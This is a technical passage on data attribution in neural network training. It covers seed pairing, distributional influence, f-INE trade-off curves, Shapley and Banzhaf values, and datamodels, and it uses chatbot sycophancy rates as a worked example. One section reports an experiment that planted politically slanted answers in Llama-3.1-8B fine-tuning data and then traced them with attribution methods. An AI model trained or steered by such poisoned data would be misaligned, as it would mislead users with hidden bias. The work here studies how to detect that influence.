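Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the gain in precision from pairing seeds in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a learning algorithm sets government policy. Sharma ran the simulation with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. In one version, the income reduced a standard measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. When Sharma analyzed the runs as if they were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval extended from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018, so even the direction of the effect was uncertain. When Sharma matched the same runs by seed, the interval extended from a reduction of 0.052 to one of 0.027. An investigator who pairs seeds therefore gets the benefit only by also analyzing the differences within pairs.

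The correlations in that study ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Sharma suggests that each seed leads the algorithm toward one of a few broad kinds of policy, and that adding the basic income adjusts the policy without changing its kind. Neural networks may not behave this way when someone removes a training example. If removing an example sends the run toward a different solution, as early disturbances did in the experiments of Kwok and colleagues, sharing a seed no longer makes the two runs similar. Then ρ falls toward zero, and the investigator again needs about 390 runs on each side. This would probably happen with the language model that Feng and colleagues trained on arithmetic puzzles, because it is sensitive to rounding.

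Pairing should work better in fine-tuning, or when an example first appears after the sensitive opening phase of training, because the two runs then share that phase. But an example that returns in every epoch disturbs the run repeatedly, and in Summers and Dinneen's experiments ongoing randomness mattered even when it began well into training. The correlation between paired runs also depends on what is measured, since two models may have almost the same loss but quite different sycophancy rates.

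A pilot of perhaps ten or twenty pairs gives a rough estimate of the correlation ρ before anyone starts hundreds of runs. Pairing takes no extra runs, and when ρ is zero it performs about as well as independent seeds. It does worse only when ρ is negative, meaning that seeds that give a higher rate with the example in the training set tend to give a lower rate when it is left out.

### When the average is enough

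An average effect may not match the effect in any single run. Removing B, for example, never lowers the sycophancy rate by exactly one point. The average is also the same for A and B, although A has a steady influence and B a rare one, and it is zero for C, although removing C changes most runs. Nguyen and colleagues similarly object that Karthikeyan and Søgaard's averages leave out the variance.

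When costs are linear, a decision depends only on the average effect, and the spread across retrainings doesn't matter. Suppose each percentage point of sycophancy costs a company $10,000, whether the rate rises from 12 to 13 or from 27 to 28. The expected cost is then $10,000 times the average rate. Removing either A or B saves $10,000 on average, and removing C saves nothing. If finding and deleting an example costs $4,000, the company should delete A or B and leave C alone.

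The argument is strongest for a developer who retrains often. Over 100 retrainings, removing A would save $1 million. Removing B would also save about $1 million, give or take $300,000, because the number of runs in which B matters would vary around ten. The argument is weaker for a single release, because all million users talk to the same model, so their number doesn't average out the randomness of the seed. The developer can still go by the expected cost only if it is indifferent between losing $10,000 for certain and a one in ten chance of losing $100,000.

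The harm may also not increase linearly with the behavior. A chatbot that is slightly too sycophantic may pass a release test, while a somewhat worse one fails and the run is wasted. With the 25 percent limit used earlier, removing A or B halves the number of failed runs, while removing C prevents them all, even though its average effect is zero.

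## The change in the whole distribution of outcomes

Mlodozeniec and colleagues define influence in a way that counts examples like C, whose removal changes the spread of outcomes but not their average. Let P be the distribution of the measurement over seeds after training on the full data, and Q the distribution after training without z. The distributional influence of z is

Δ(P, Q),

where Δ is any rule that expresses the difference between two distributions as a number.

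### Mean, variance and Wasserstein influence

Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest three such rules. Mean influence is the same as the average effect. Variance influence is the variance of Q minus the variance of P, so it is positive when removing the example makes the outcomes more spread out. Wasserstein influence measures how far the outcomes in P would have to move to match those in Q.

When each run yields a single number, the Wasserstein distance is easy to compute. Sort the results from both sets of runs and match the lowest with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on. For example B, this gives:

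| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 |
| Without B | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 |

Five of the ten matched pairs differ by two points. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the square root of the average squared gap. The average squared gap here is 2, so the distance is about 1.41 points.

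| Example removed | Mean influence | Variance after removal | Variance influence | Wasserstein-2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 17 | −7 | 1.41 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −24 | 4.90 |

C now comes first by a wide margin.

Sorting the results removes the link between each result and its seed. Removing B lowered one run from 28 to 18, but the same ten rates would result if five runs had each dropped by two points. A developer who will train again with a new seed doesn't need to tell these cases apart, but a company investigating the tenth model does, so it needs the single-run effect.

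The Wasserstein distance also doesn't show the direction of a change. Suppose removing a fourth example doubles every run's distance from 20, so that the rates range from 4 to 36. Its Wasserstein distance is 4.90, the same as C's. But removing C cuts the number of runs above the 25 percent limit from two to zero, while removing the fourth example raises it to three. Anyone who reports a Wasserstein distance should also report the changes in mean and variance, which have a sign.

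The ranking also depends on the choice of distance. With the average of the plain gaps instead of their squares, A and B tie at 1 and C scores 4. B ranks above A in the table only because squaring gives extra weight to large moves. In a summary of their work, Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that different data may be the most influential under different measures. Statistics alone can't determine which measure is right, because that depends on how bad each outcome would be.

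Noise also nearly always makes two similar distributions look further apart than they are, because a distance can't be negative. An estimated difference in means, which can be negative, is as likely to be too low as too high. If sycophancy rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, two sets of ten runs on identical data will typically be about three points apart. To see how much distance chance alone produces, an investigator can pool all the runs, split them at random into two groups, recompute the distance and repeat this many times.

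Changes in variance can also take many runs to detect. If results roughly follow a bell curve, detecting a fall in variance from 24 to 17 by the usual standard takes about 260 independent runs with the example and as many without it. C's effect is much easier to detect, since a handful of runs without C would all give 20.

### Examples that change the spread

Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that real training can produce effects like C's. In one experiment, they trained small networks to fit a curve to artificial data points and recorded the prediction at one test input. Removing point 30 shifted the average prediction most, but point 31 was the most influential by Wasserstein distance. Removing point 31 moved the average only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more with one another. One would expect this of a point that constrains the curve where there is little other data.

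They also searched MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for training images whose removal would change the variance of a measurement a lot but its mean very little. Retraining without those images had the predicted effect.

To make such predictions without retraining, they train several models on the full data and use unrolled differentiation to estimate how each run's measurement would shift if an example were absent. They add each shift to that run's measurement to get a predicted set of outcomes. They tested this on the concrete-strength network by removing a subset of the data. The predicted outcomes were closer than the original ones to the outcomes of real retraining, both in their means and in Wasserstein distance.

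Each run has its own shift, so the method could in principle predict C's effect, which is to raise the low runs and lower the high ones. B's effect would be harder to predict, because if run 10 ends somewhere quite different without B, a straight-line estimate based on a tiny change in B's importance may miss the difference.

At a larger scale, Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked the training images of a model that generates artworks. The top-ranked images differed between Wasserstein influence, mean influence and single-run influence. So the choice of definition matters for large models as well, although the disagreement doesn't show which ranking is right.

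Their most practical result concerns data pruning, which means removing training examples to improve a model. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds and used influence functions to choose 5,000 images to remove. They chose the images either separately for each seed, using only that seed's model, or once for all seeds, using scores averaged over the ten models. Retraining with the original seeds improved accuracy in both cases, but removing the shared set improved it more on average.

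The separate lists should have had the advantage, because each was tailored to the seed that the researchers then reused. They did worse, which suggests that much of an influence function's estimate for a particular seed is error. (MAGIC predicted single runs well, but it follows the actual run.) The result supports averaging over seeds, but it isn't evidence for the variance or Wasserstein versions, because the averaged list used mean influence.

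### From unrolled differentiation to influence functions

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that unrolled differentiation and the less compute-intensive influence functions converge if training continues long enough. Their proof doesn't require a convex loss.

Every training step updates both the weights and the response r, the rate at which the weights change as z is phased out. The proof requires the learning rate to shrink so that the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The weights can then move any distance, while the noise from randomly chosen batches dies away. They settle where the gradient of the average loss is zero.

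Suppose the weights settle at a local minimum, where no small change to them lowers the loss. As they approach it, the curvature of the loss stops changing. Each unit of training time then adds z's gradient to r and subtracts the curvature times r. In a network with a single weight, where z's gradient is 6 and the curvature is 2, r changes at a rate of 6 − 2r. It rises when it is below 3 and falls when it is above 3, so it settles at 3, the gradient divided by the curvature, whatever its earlier value was. With many weights, the same balance gives H⁻¹∇ℓ_z, the core of the influence function.

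Different seeds lead to different minima, and the result holds at each one. An investigator can therefore train several models on the full data, shift each by its own influence function divided by the number of training examples, and treat the shifted models as an approximate sample of models trained without z.

This may explain how influence functions can describe the distribution well and still fail on single runs. Suppose half of all runs end in a region where the sycophancy rate is 15 percent and half in a region where it is 25 percent. Removing z lowers the rate by one point in each region, but it also disturbs training enough that many runs switch regions. If equal numbers of runs switch in each direction, half the runs will end at 14 percent and half at 24, as the influence functions predict. But a run that switches from the higher region to the lower one drops from 25 percent to 14,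 which is eleven points instead of the predicted one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues make a similar argument against fixing the seed.

The theorem rests on several assumptions besides the shrinking learning rate. The loss must be smooth, and the weights and the response must stay bounded. In any direction where the loss curves, the size of the curvature must stay above some fixed positive value. Once near a minimum, an idealized noiseless run must reliably reach it by a path of limited length. The theorem covers only runs that end at a minimum, because the response can grow without limit at a saddle point, where the loss is level but falls away in some direction.

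Many networks have perfectly flat directions. For example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it often leaves the output unchanged. These directions have no curvature to pull the response back, so whatever training adds to the response along them stays there. The theorem assumes that z's gradient has no component in the flat directions at the minimum. Even under this assumption, it gives the influence function plus a remainder in the flat directions that depends on the history of the run.

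Flat directions also make the Hessian non-invertible. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use a substitute that inverts the Hessian only along the curved directions. Kreer, Wu and colleagues, in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by averaging over a probability distribution of weights instead of using a single setting of the weights.

On the Concrete dataset, the remainder hardly mattered, because moving along the flat directions barely changed the measurement. The correlation between the predictions of unrolled differentiation and influence functions reached about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates.

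Large language models are much further from the theorem's conditions. Developers usually stop training before the weights settle, so the timing of an example can still matter. The theorem also assumes plain gradient steps on independently drawn batches, but developers generally use more elaborate update rules and shuffle the data.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem only shows when one derivative approaches another that takes more compute to calculate. Both describe small shifts around the point a run has already reached, so both can be wrong about the distribution if deleting an example makes some regions more likely and others less. In a second theorem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues model trained weights as draws concentrated on the points with the lowest loss, and show that influence functions then give the best small shift. But they assume that z's own loss is the same at all of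 those points. Removing z therefore can't favor one point over another, which rules out one of the main ways an example could change how often a model turns out sycophantic.

### Telling the runs apart

*f-INE* replaces the distance between distributions with a guessing game. Someone sees the measurement from one newly trained model and has to guess whether its training data included z. The easier it is to guess correctly, the more influential z is.

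The guesser can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a guess that z was missing when it was present, and a miss is a guess that z was present when it was missing. The trade-off curve gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate. If z has no effect, the guesser can do no better than flag models at random, so a false-alarm rate of 5 percent comes with a miss rate of 95 percent. The curve is lower for an influential example. *f-INE* calls an example's trade-off curve its f-influence.

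The curve comes from research on privacy. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) used it to describe how well an attacker could tell from published results whether the data included a particular person's record. They kept the whole curve to avoid what they call "premature summarization", the loss of information from reducing it to one or two numbers too early.

*f-INE* gives an example of why a single number can be inadequate. Removing one suspect data point always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing another raises it by a full point, but only in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. A developer who will retrain once and wants a dependable improvement should delete the first point, but one who will train many models and keep the best should delete the second, since ten runs give a 65 percent chance of at least one full-point gain.

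The trade-off curves of these two data points can cross. Suppose accuracy otherwise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs. The guesser's chance of noticing each deletion is then:

| False alarms allowed | Sure gain of 0.1 points | One in ten chance of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2.3 percent | 9.3 percent |
| 50 percent | 63 percent | 55 percent |

A strict guesser finds the rare, large gain easier to detect, while a lenient one finds the small, certain gain easier. *f-INE* concludes that when training is random, examples can't be strictly ranked by influence until someone chooses a criterion.

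### Whether many small steps restore a single ranking

*f-INE* then argues that a single ranking does exist in practice. Training consists of many small update steps, each of which reveals very little about whether z was in the data. Dong and colleagues proved that when many nearly undetectable differences combine, the overall trade-off curve approaches that of two bell curves of equal width whose centers are μ standard deviations apart. This resembles the central limit theorem, by which sums of many small random quantities tend toward a bell curve. The total μ is the square root of the sum of the steps' squared μ values, so 10,000 steps with a μ of 0.01 each give a total of 1. Trade-off curves of this kind never cross, so if every example had one, sorting the examples by μ would rank them all.

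But the theorem concerns someone who sees the result of every step. A sycophancy rate is one number measured at the end of training, and someone who sees only that number can do no better than someone who watched the whole run. The combined curve is therefore a limit on how detectable an example can be. In its composition theorem, *f-INE* describes the data as "at most" this influential. But when it argues for a single ranking, it treats the limit as the actual curve, even though two actual curves within such limits can still cross.

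The theorem also requires that no single step contribute too much. In 15 epochs of fine-tuning, each example appears in only 15 batches, however many steps the run has, so a few steps may account for most of the example's effect.

Combining many tiny contributions does not always produce a bell curve. Pandey, Maleki and Kulkarni (2025), in *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I*, worked out which trade-off curves can arise when nearly undetectable steps combine. One possibility is the bell-curve family, and another comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. Suppose that each of 10,000 steps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an abrupt change in a model's behavior, and that z doubles that chance. Any single step gives little evidence of whether z was included. Over a whole run, the number of changes averages about two with z and one without it, and the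 trade-off curve for those counts stays outside the bell-curve family no matter how many steps there are. Pandey and colleagues also note that trade-off curves in general are only partially ordered, meaning that for some pairs neither curve is lower throughout.

For two bell curves of equal width, μ is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, so an example with no effect on the mean has a μ of zero. Removing C doesn't change the mean, but the removal is still easy to detect. The MNIST images that changed the variance much more than the mean are evidence that such effects occur in real networks. The argument for a single ranking leaves out these effects, although they are the main reason to look beyond the average.

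### Estimating f-influence from one run

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with and without the data. *f-INE* instead estimates it from copies of the model saved during a single run. For each copy, it takes one random batch with the suspect data added and another without it. It measures how closely each batch's gradient matches the gradient of a test question, which approximates how much a training step on that batch would improve the answer. To remove trends common to all runs, it subtracts the same measurement made on an auxiliary model trained alongside the main one. The two resulting sets of numbers stand in for P and Q. The method tries many cutoffs for separating the two sets, converts the false-alarm and miss rates at each cutoff into a value of μ, and keeps the value with the largest magnitude.

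This procedure trains the model on the suspect data throughout, so it includes no run without that data. It measures variation between batches and between moments in one run, whereas the definition concerns variation between retrained models. Keeping the largest μ is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If the trade-off curve belonged to the bell-curve family, every cutoff would give the same μ apart from noise, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

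*f-INE*'s scores are more stable than those of earlier methods. In one test on MNIST, the researchers swapped the order of the first two images of the digit 1. Influence functions and two other gradient-based methods, TRAK and TracIn, gave the first image very different scores before and after the swap. Their scores were also inconsistent across seeds, while *f-INE*'s were mostly consistent. This consistency is an advantage for someone who wants to know what the data tends to do, but it may not be for someone investigating one model, because an image's position can change its actual effect in that run.

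*f-INE*'s method is more stable, but it was barely more accurate than the best earlier method. The researchers mislabeled 20 percent of the MNIST images and checked how early they appeared in each method's ranking. *f-INE*'s method did 3.83 percent better than influence functions and 13.85 percent better than TRAK, but only 0.05 percent better than TracIn. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, it again performed about as well as TracIn.

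The largest test used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned it on a set of instructions and answers that included 50 added answers slanted against Joe Biden, and did the same for abortion. Compared with a model fine-tuned on the clean data, these models gave 40 percent more negative responses about Biden and 60 percent more about abortion, measured on ten two-choice questions for each subject. The method then ranked the training examples by their influence on those responses. For Biden, the top 20 percent of the ranking contained more than 60 percent of the added examples, compared with 44 percent for the gradient-based method LESS and about 20 percent expected from a random ranking.

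The comparison with the clean model is good evidence that the planted examples together made the answers more negative. The ranking is weaker evidence about any one of them. The researchers counted how many of the planted examples the method found, but that count doesn't measure how much the model would have changed without a particular example.

One of the planted answers was a short story about Biden's childhood with a subtle negative slant. *f-INE*'s method gave it a score of 2.64 and placed it in the top 10 percent, while LESS scored it at 0.04 and did not rank it among the most influential. The gradient similarities with and without the story had nearly the same average, but one set had a long tail that the other lacked. Comparing whole distributions can therefore reveal a difference that comparing averages would miss. The result also fits poorly with the bell-curve theory, under which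 two distributions with the same average would be indistinguishable.

### Detectable effects and important ones

How easy an effect is to detect depends on its size relative to the variation between runs. Suppose a behavior has a standard deviation of 0.01 points between runs, and removing an example shifts it by 0.02 points. If the results follow a bell curve, μ is 2. It is also 2 for a behavior with a standard deviation of five points that shifts by ten. In both cases, a guesser allowed a 5 percent false alarm rate would detect the deletion 64 percent of the time, but users would notice only the ten-point change.

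In the ten-run table, every rate on the full data is even and every rate without A is odd, so someone who knew the table could always tell from a run's rate whether A was in the training data. F-influence therefore ranks A above C, although removing A changes each rate by only one point. The perfect separation is an accident of the round numbers, but a small change is also easy to detect whenever a behavior is very stable from run to run. Wasserstein distance ranks A last because it measures the change in percentage points of sycophancy.

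Saying that data produced sycophancy means claiming that it increased the behavior by enough to matter. A trade-off curve or a Wasserstein distance can show that the data changed the distribution of outcomes, but the claim also needs a direction and a size. The difference in means gives both. If the spread matters too, the developer can choose a Δ that fits the decision, such as the change in the share of runs above the 25 percent limit. Removing A or B lowers that share from 20 to 10 percent, and detecting a fall of that size takes about 200 independent runs per condition.

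## Why an example's effect depends on the rest of the data

Every definition so far is based on removing an example from one fixed dataset. Some researchers consider this the wrong test, because it can miss the effects of redundant examples. If a dataset contains two copies of a flattering answer, deleting one may change nothing, since the model still learns from the other. In that case, an investigator who deletes one example at a time will conclude that neither copy had an effect, even if together they caused much of the model's flattery. Extra training runs don't help, because the effect of deleting either copy alone really is zero.

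Let X and Y be two such copies. To set chance aside, the rates below are averages over seeds.

| Copies in the training data | Average sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Only X | 20 |
| Only Y | 20 |
| Both | 20 |

Suppose the training data contains two copies of an example, and either copy alone raises the rate of a behavior by ten points. Each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero because the other copy remains, but removing both lowers the rate by ten points.

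Single deletions can also overstate an effect. Suppose two other examples matter only in combination, perhaps because one teaches the chatbot to work out what the user believes and the other teaches it to repeat that belief. The rate is 20 with both examples and 10 with only one or neither. Deleting either one lowers the rate by 10 points, so their leave-one-out effects add up to 20 points, twice the effect of deleting both.

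### Shapley and Banzhaf values

One response is to average an example's effect over many possible sets of companions. For a subset S of the training data, let U(S) be the measurement after training on S, averaged over seeds. Let Aₖ be the average of U(S ∪ z) − U(S) over every S that contains k examples, none of them z. In a dataset of n examples, k runs from 0 to n − 1, and the last of these numbers, Aₙ₋₁, is the average effect from earlier. The Shapley value of z is the plain average of all n numbers:

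(1/n) (A₀ + A₁ + … + Aₙ₋₁).

The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every subset instead of every subset size:

(1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [U(S ∪ z) − U(S)],

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets without z. Most subsets contain about half the data. With 1,000 other examples, about 95 percent of subsets contain between 469 and 531 of them, so the Banzhaf value mostly describes training on half-size datasets.

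The Shapley and Banzhaf values both come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. John Banzhaf proposed the Banzhaf value in the 1960s to measure voting power, although Lionel Penrose had introduced it in 1946, as Wang and Jia (2022) note in *Data Banzhaf*.

X and Y each get 5 points under both definitions. The Banzhaf value is an example's average gain over all subsets of the other examples. X adds 10 points to the half of the subsets without Y and nothing to the half with Y, so its average gain is 5. The Shapley value is an example's average gain when examples join the dataset one at a time in random order. X joins before Y half the time, so its average gain is again 5.

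The two values differ when a third copy is added. Each copy now joins first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 3.33 and the three add up to 10. Only a quarter of subsets lack both of the other copies, so each Banzhaf value is 2.5 and the three add up to 7.5. Shapley values always add up to the difference between training on all the data and training on none of it, which makes them useful for dividing payment or blame.

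Neither value predicts what happens when someone deletes X. The two examples that matter only in combination also get 5 points each, although deleting either one removes the whole effect and deleting X removes none.

### Overdetermination

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when each of several causes would have been enough to produce it. In a standard example, two fires merge and destroy a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. If we test each fire by asking whether the house would have survived without it, we conclude that neither fire caused the damage. Leave-one-out retraining applies the same test to each training example.

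The philosopher J. L. Mackie, in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), described a cause as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. In *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), the legal scholar Richard Wright developed a related test for courts, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The first fire, dry timber and a lack of rain form such a set because they are sufficient together but not without the fire.

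X passes this test. Training on everything except Y gives a rate of 20, and taking X out of that set lowers the rate to 10. Y passes for the same reason.

Wright's test gives a yes or no, while the Banzhaf value gives a degree. Suppose the outcome is whether the average rate exceeds 15 percent, and adding data never brings the rate back down to 15 percent or less. An example then passes Wright's test if adding it to at least one subset raises the rate above 15 percent. Its Banzhaf value is the share of subsets for which this happens, which is one half for X.

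The test is permissive. In a dataset with a thousand interchangeable copies of an example, every copy is a cause, even though each has a Shapley value of only 0.01 points. Sycophancy spread over a whole preference dataset might be similar, with the dataset clearly responsible but no single example noticeably so.

Training order also matters. If X comes first and teaches the model to flatter, the loss on Y may already be low when Y arrives, so Y barely changes the weights. X caused the flattery in that run, but deleting X would have no effect, because the model would learn to flatter from Y instead. Philosophers call this preemption. Splitting the credit equally between the two copies describes what happens across many seeds, but it doesn't identify which copy taught this particular model.

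### Estimates from random subsets

Twenty examples have more than a million subsets, so nobody can train on every subset of a real dataset. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained models on a sample of the subsets instead. They defined the memorization of a training image as the probability that a model trained on the image predicts its label in the dataset, minus that probability for a model trained without the image. A mislabeled photograph can score close to 1, because a model rarely predicts the wrong label unless it was trained on the photograph. The influence of a training image on a test image is the same difference, measured for the probability of predicting the test image's label.

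For CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 training photographs in 100 categories, they trained 4,000 models, each on a random 70 percent of the data. For any one photograph, about 2,800 models had trained on it and about 1,200 had not. They compared the success rates of the two groups:

E[f(S, s) | z in S] − E[f(S, s) | z not in S].

Every model has its own subset S and its own seed s, so this difference averages over data and seeds at once. (Such averages are subset-averaged effects, like the Shapley and Banzhaf values.) Each subset needs only one training run, and every model contributes to the estimate for every photograph. Detecting a one-point effect of a single example on the sycophancy rate took about 390 runs with it and 390 without it. If an investigator trains 780 models on random halves of the data, then for each example in the dataset, about 390 models will have trained with it and about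 390 without it. The number of models needed is somewhat higher than 780, because the changing data adds to the spread between models.

The strongest effects were repeatable. Feldman and Zhang used two separate sets of 2,000 models to select 1,095 and 1,062 pairs of training and test images with a large influence, and about 82 percent of the pairs in each list were also in the other. They removed the training images in such pairs from the full dataset and trained 100 models on the rest. Accuracy fell by 2.54 percentage points, 2.38 of which came from the 888 test images that the method had linked to the removed ones. The estimates made on 70 percent of the data therefore identified real effects on the full dataset.

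Most of those 888 test images depended heavily on only one training image, so they had little redundancy. Feldman and Zhang say that a half-size version of their estimate is close to the Shapley value, but the average they describe, which is over all subsets, is the Banzhaf value.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) adapted the estimator to text, and Meeus, Shilov and colleagues used it to study redundancy in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025). Their dataset contained 1,000 ordinary question-and-answer records and 100 groups of five near-copies, whose answers differed by about a word. They fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 times, each time on a random half of the data. Including an ordinary record lowered the model's loss on that record by 1.41 on average, but including a record with near-copies lowered it by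 only 0.50. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-copies much more closely, scoring 0.36 on a measure of textual overlap, compared with 0.07 for the others.

Averaging over random halves of the data reduces the masking but doesn't remove it. If any one of five copies had the same effect as all five, each would be credited with a sixteenth of the group's effect, because a random half lacks the other four about one time in sixteen. The observed drop to about a third suggests that near-copies are only partial substitutes. Meeus and colleagues recommend looking at how all the training examples affect a given record. The largest influence was about nine times the second largest for ordinary records, but only 1.3 times for records with near-copies.

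### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used random subsets to make predictions. A datamodel predicts a measurement from a list of which examples the training set included, without looking at their contents. The linear version assigns each example a fixed weight θ and adds up the weights of the examples present:

g(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the examples i in S.

They trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and found the weights by regression. They measured the margin, which is the model's score for the right category minus its highest score for a wrong one. On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margin of 100 models trained on each half. That correlation pools many test images, so differences in their difficulty help raise it, but the relationship also held for individual images.

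Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, proved that if the regression has no penalty on large weights, each example's best-fitting weight is its average effect over random subsets. If each example has a 50% chance of inclusion, these weights are the Banzhaf values, as Wang and Jia point out. Ilyas and colleagues did use a penalty, which sets small weights to zero.

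The weights on X and Y depend on how much of the data each subset includes. X matters only when Y is absent, so if each subset includes each example with probability p, the weight on X is 10 × (1 − p).

| Share of data in each subset | Weight on each copy | Predicted effect of deleting both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 | 18 |
| 50 percent | 5 | 10 |
| 70 percent | 3 | 6 |
| 90 percent | 1 | 2 |

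The true effect is 0 for deleting one copy and 10 for deleting both. Estimates from random halves of the data correctly predict the effect of deleting both, but only because there are exactly two copies. With three copies, they predict an effect of 7.5 for deleting all three, instead of 10.

The best subset size depends on the example. Ilyas and colleagues consider a photograph of a plane against a blue sky, in a dataset with many similar photographs. Large subsets nearly always contain enough of these similar photographs, so the regression gives each one a weight near zero. Small subsets sometimes lack most of the group, which lets the regression divide the group's effect among its members. When the prediction for an unusual photograph depends on only a few training images, large subsets are better for identifying those images.

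Saunshi and colleagues show that the sum of individual effects can greatly underestimate the effect of deleting a group of examples together. Suppose a model answers correctly only when its training set includes more than half of a group of related examples. If training subsets usually contain more than half, deleting one example rarely changes the answer, but deleting a large part of the group does. The effect of the group deletion can exceed the sum of the individual effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of examples deleted.

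Part of the difficulty comes from the scale of measurement. A probability can't rise above 1, so once there are plenty of related examples, each additional one adds almost nothing. In a smoother version of the same illustration, where the probability rises gradually, the effects add up exactly when measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). A sycophancy rate also has a ceiling, so log-odds may be better when many examples push in the same direction.

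### Data Banzhaf and noisy training

Wang and Jia proposed the Banzhaf value for data because training is noisy. They computed values for 20 CIFAR-10 images in five runs with different seeds and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out effects, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values.

The leave-one-out effect, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are all weighted sums of the scores of trained models, so an error in a heavily weighted score changes the result most. A leave-one-out effect depends on just two scores. The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight, so the few subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the data each count heavily. The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight, regardless of size.

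Their theorem concerns two examples, one of which beats the other by at least τ on average at every subset size. The safety margin is the smallest total disturbance to the scores that could reverse their order. It is τ for leave-one-out effects and τ × 2^(n/2 − 1) for the Banzhaf value, which has the largest margin of any semivalue. (A semivalue is a weighted average of an example's effects in which the weights depend only on subset size.)

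The exponential margin protects less than it seems to, because the total disturbance also grows with the number of subsets. If each of the 2ⁿ scores has a typical error of σ, the total is about σ × 2^(n/2). That is within the margin only if σ is less than half of τ, but the noise from seeds is often much larger than the difference between two examples. Wang and Jia acknowledge that their guarantee covers the worst case, in which errors may be chosen to do harm. Independent errors from seeds partly cancel, which helps to explain the stable rankings, but the theorem doesn't establish how many models an investigator must train to get them.

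When Wang and Jia used the values to find mislabeled examples, the Banzhaf value had the best score on only 6 of 13 datasets, despite its stability.

### Extensions and disputes for large models

*dattri* (Deng, Li et al., 2024), a software library for data attribution, leaves out Shapley and Banzhaf methods because repeated retraining is infeasible at large scale. One way to reduce the retraining is to value whole sources of data instead of single examples. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi et al., 2025) does this for preference data. Five sources can form 31 combinations, which would normally require 31 training runs, but its method needs only five, one per source.

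Their method applies to a family of algorithms that train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, relative to a reference model. They add up the changes that each data source makes to an answer's log-probability to reconstruct the effect of any combination of sources. They prove that the sum is exact, up to a constant for each prompt, if developers train on one source after another, use the latest model as the new reference each time, and reach the unique optimum at every stage. Real training only approximates these conditions.

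Duplicates also have a different effect under the sequential procedure. Suppose two sources have identical contents, and each raises the log-odds of a flattering answer by 1. Training on them in turn raises the log-odds by 2, but training on the combined data raises them by only 1 at the optimum, because the second source adds nothing new. A developer who mixes all the sources together therefore can't assume that the sequential values apply. With one run per source, an unlucky seed also affects the result for every combination that includes that source, although repeating five runs with several seeds is much easier than repeating 31.

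Another way to reduce the computation is to study smaller models. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets. On most tests, the losses of models with 57 million weights correlated highly with those of models with 760 million. For image classifiers, datamodels estimated from networks a thousandth the size of the largest predicted its losses almost as well as datamodels estimated from the largest network itself, with rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.21. Both correlations are low, and it is uncertain whether a behavior such as backing down when challenged would carry over from small models to large ones in the same way.

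Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, raise the more basic objection that, although a developer has to decide how to train on the full dataset, nothing determines how to train on a tiny part of it. In their example, a regression with 1,000 records and 100 variables has no unique solution on subsets of fewer than 100 records. An analyst could switch to another method for those subsets or treat them as worthless. Both choices are defensible, but they can produce different values, and a dishonest analyst can pick the one that favors a particular contributor.

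This affects the Shapley value much more than the Banzhaf value. In one example, subsets of fewer than 100 records carry a tenth of the weight in the Shapley value and almost none in the Banzhaf value. But with half-size datasets, the analyst also has to decide whether to train for longer, because a model trained on half the data for the same number of epochs gets half as many weight updates.

### Datasets nobody trained on

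A subset average describes models trained on only part of the data, which can behave differently from a model trained on all of it. Feldman and Zhang's models, trained on 70 percent of CIFAR-100, were about 72 percent accurate, compared with 76 percent for models trained on the full dataset. If a company wants to know what X did to a chatbot it trained with Y present, a subset average combines that case with many in which Y was absent. Ilyas and Engstrom's objection to averaging over seeds applies here too. Both had worked on *Datamodels*, which states that it studies "model classes, not specific models".

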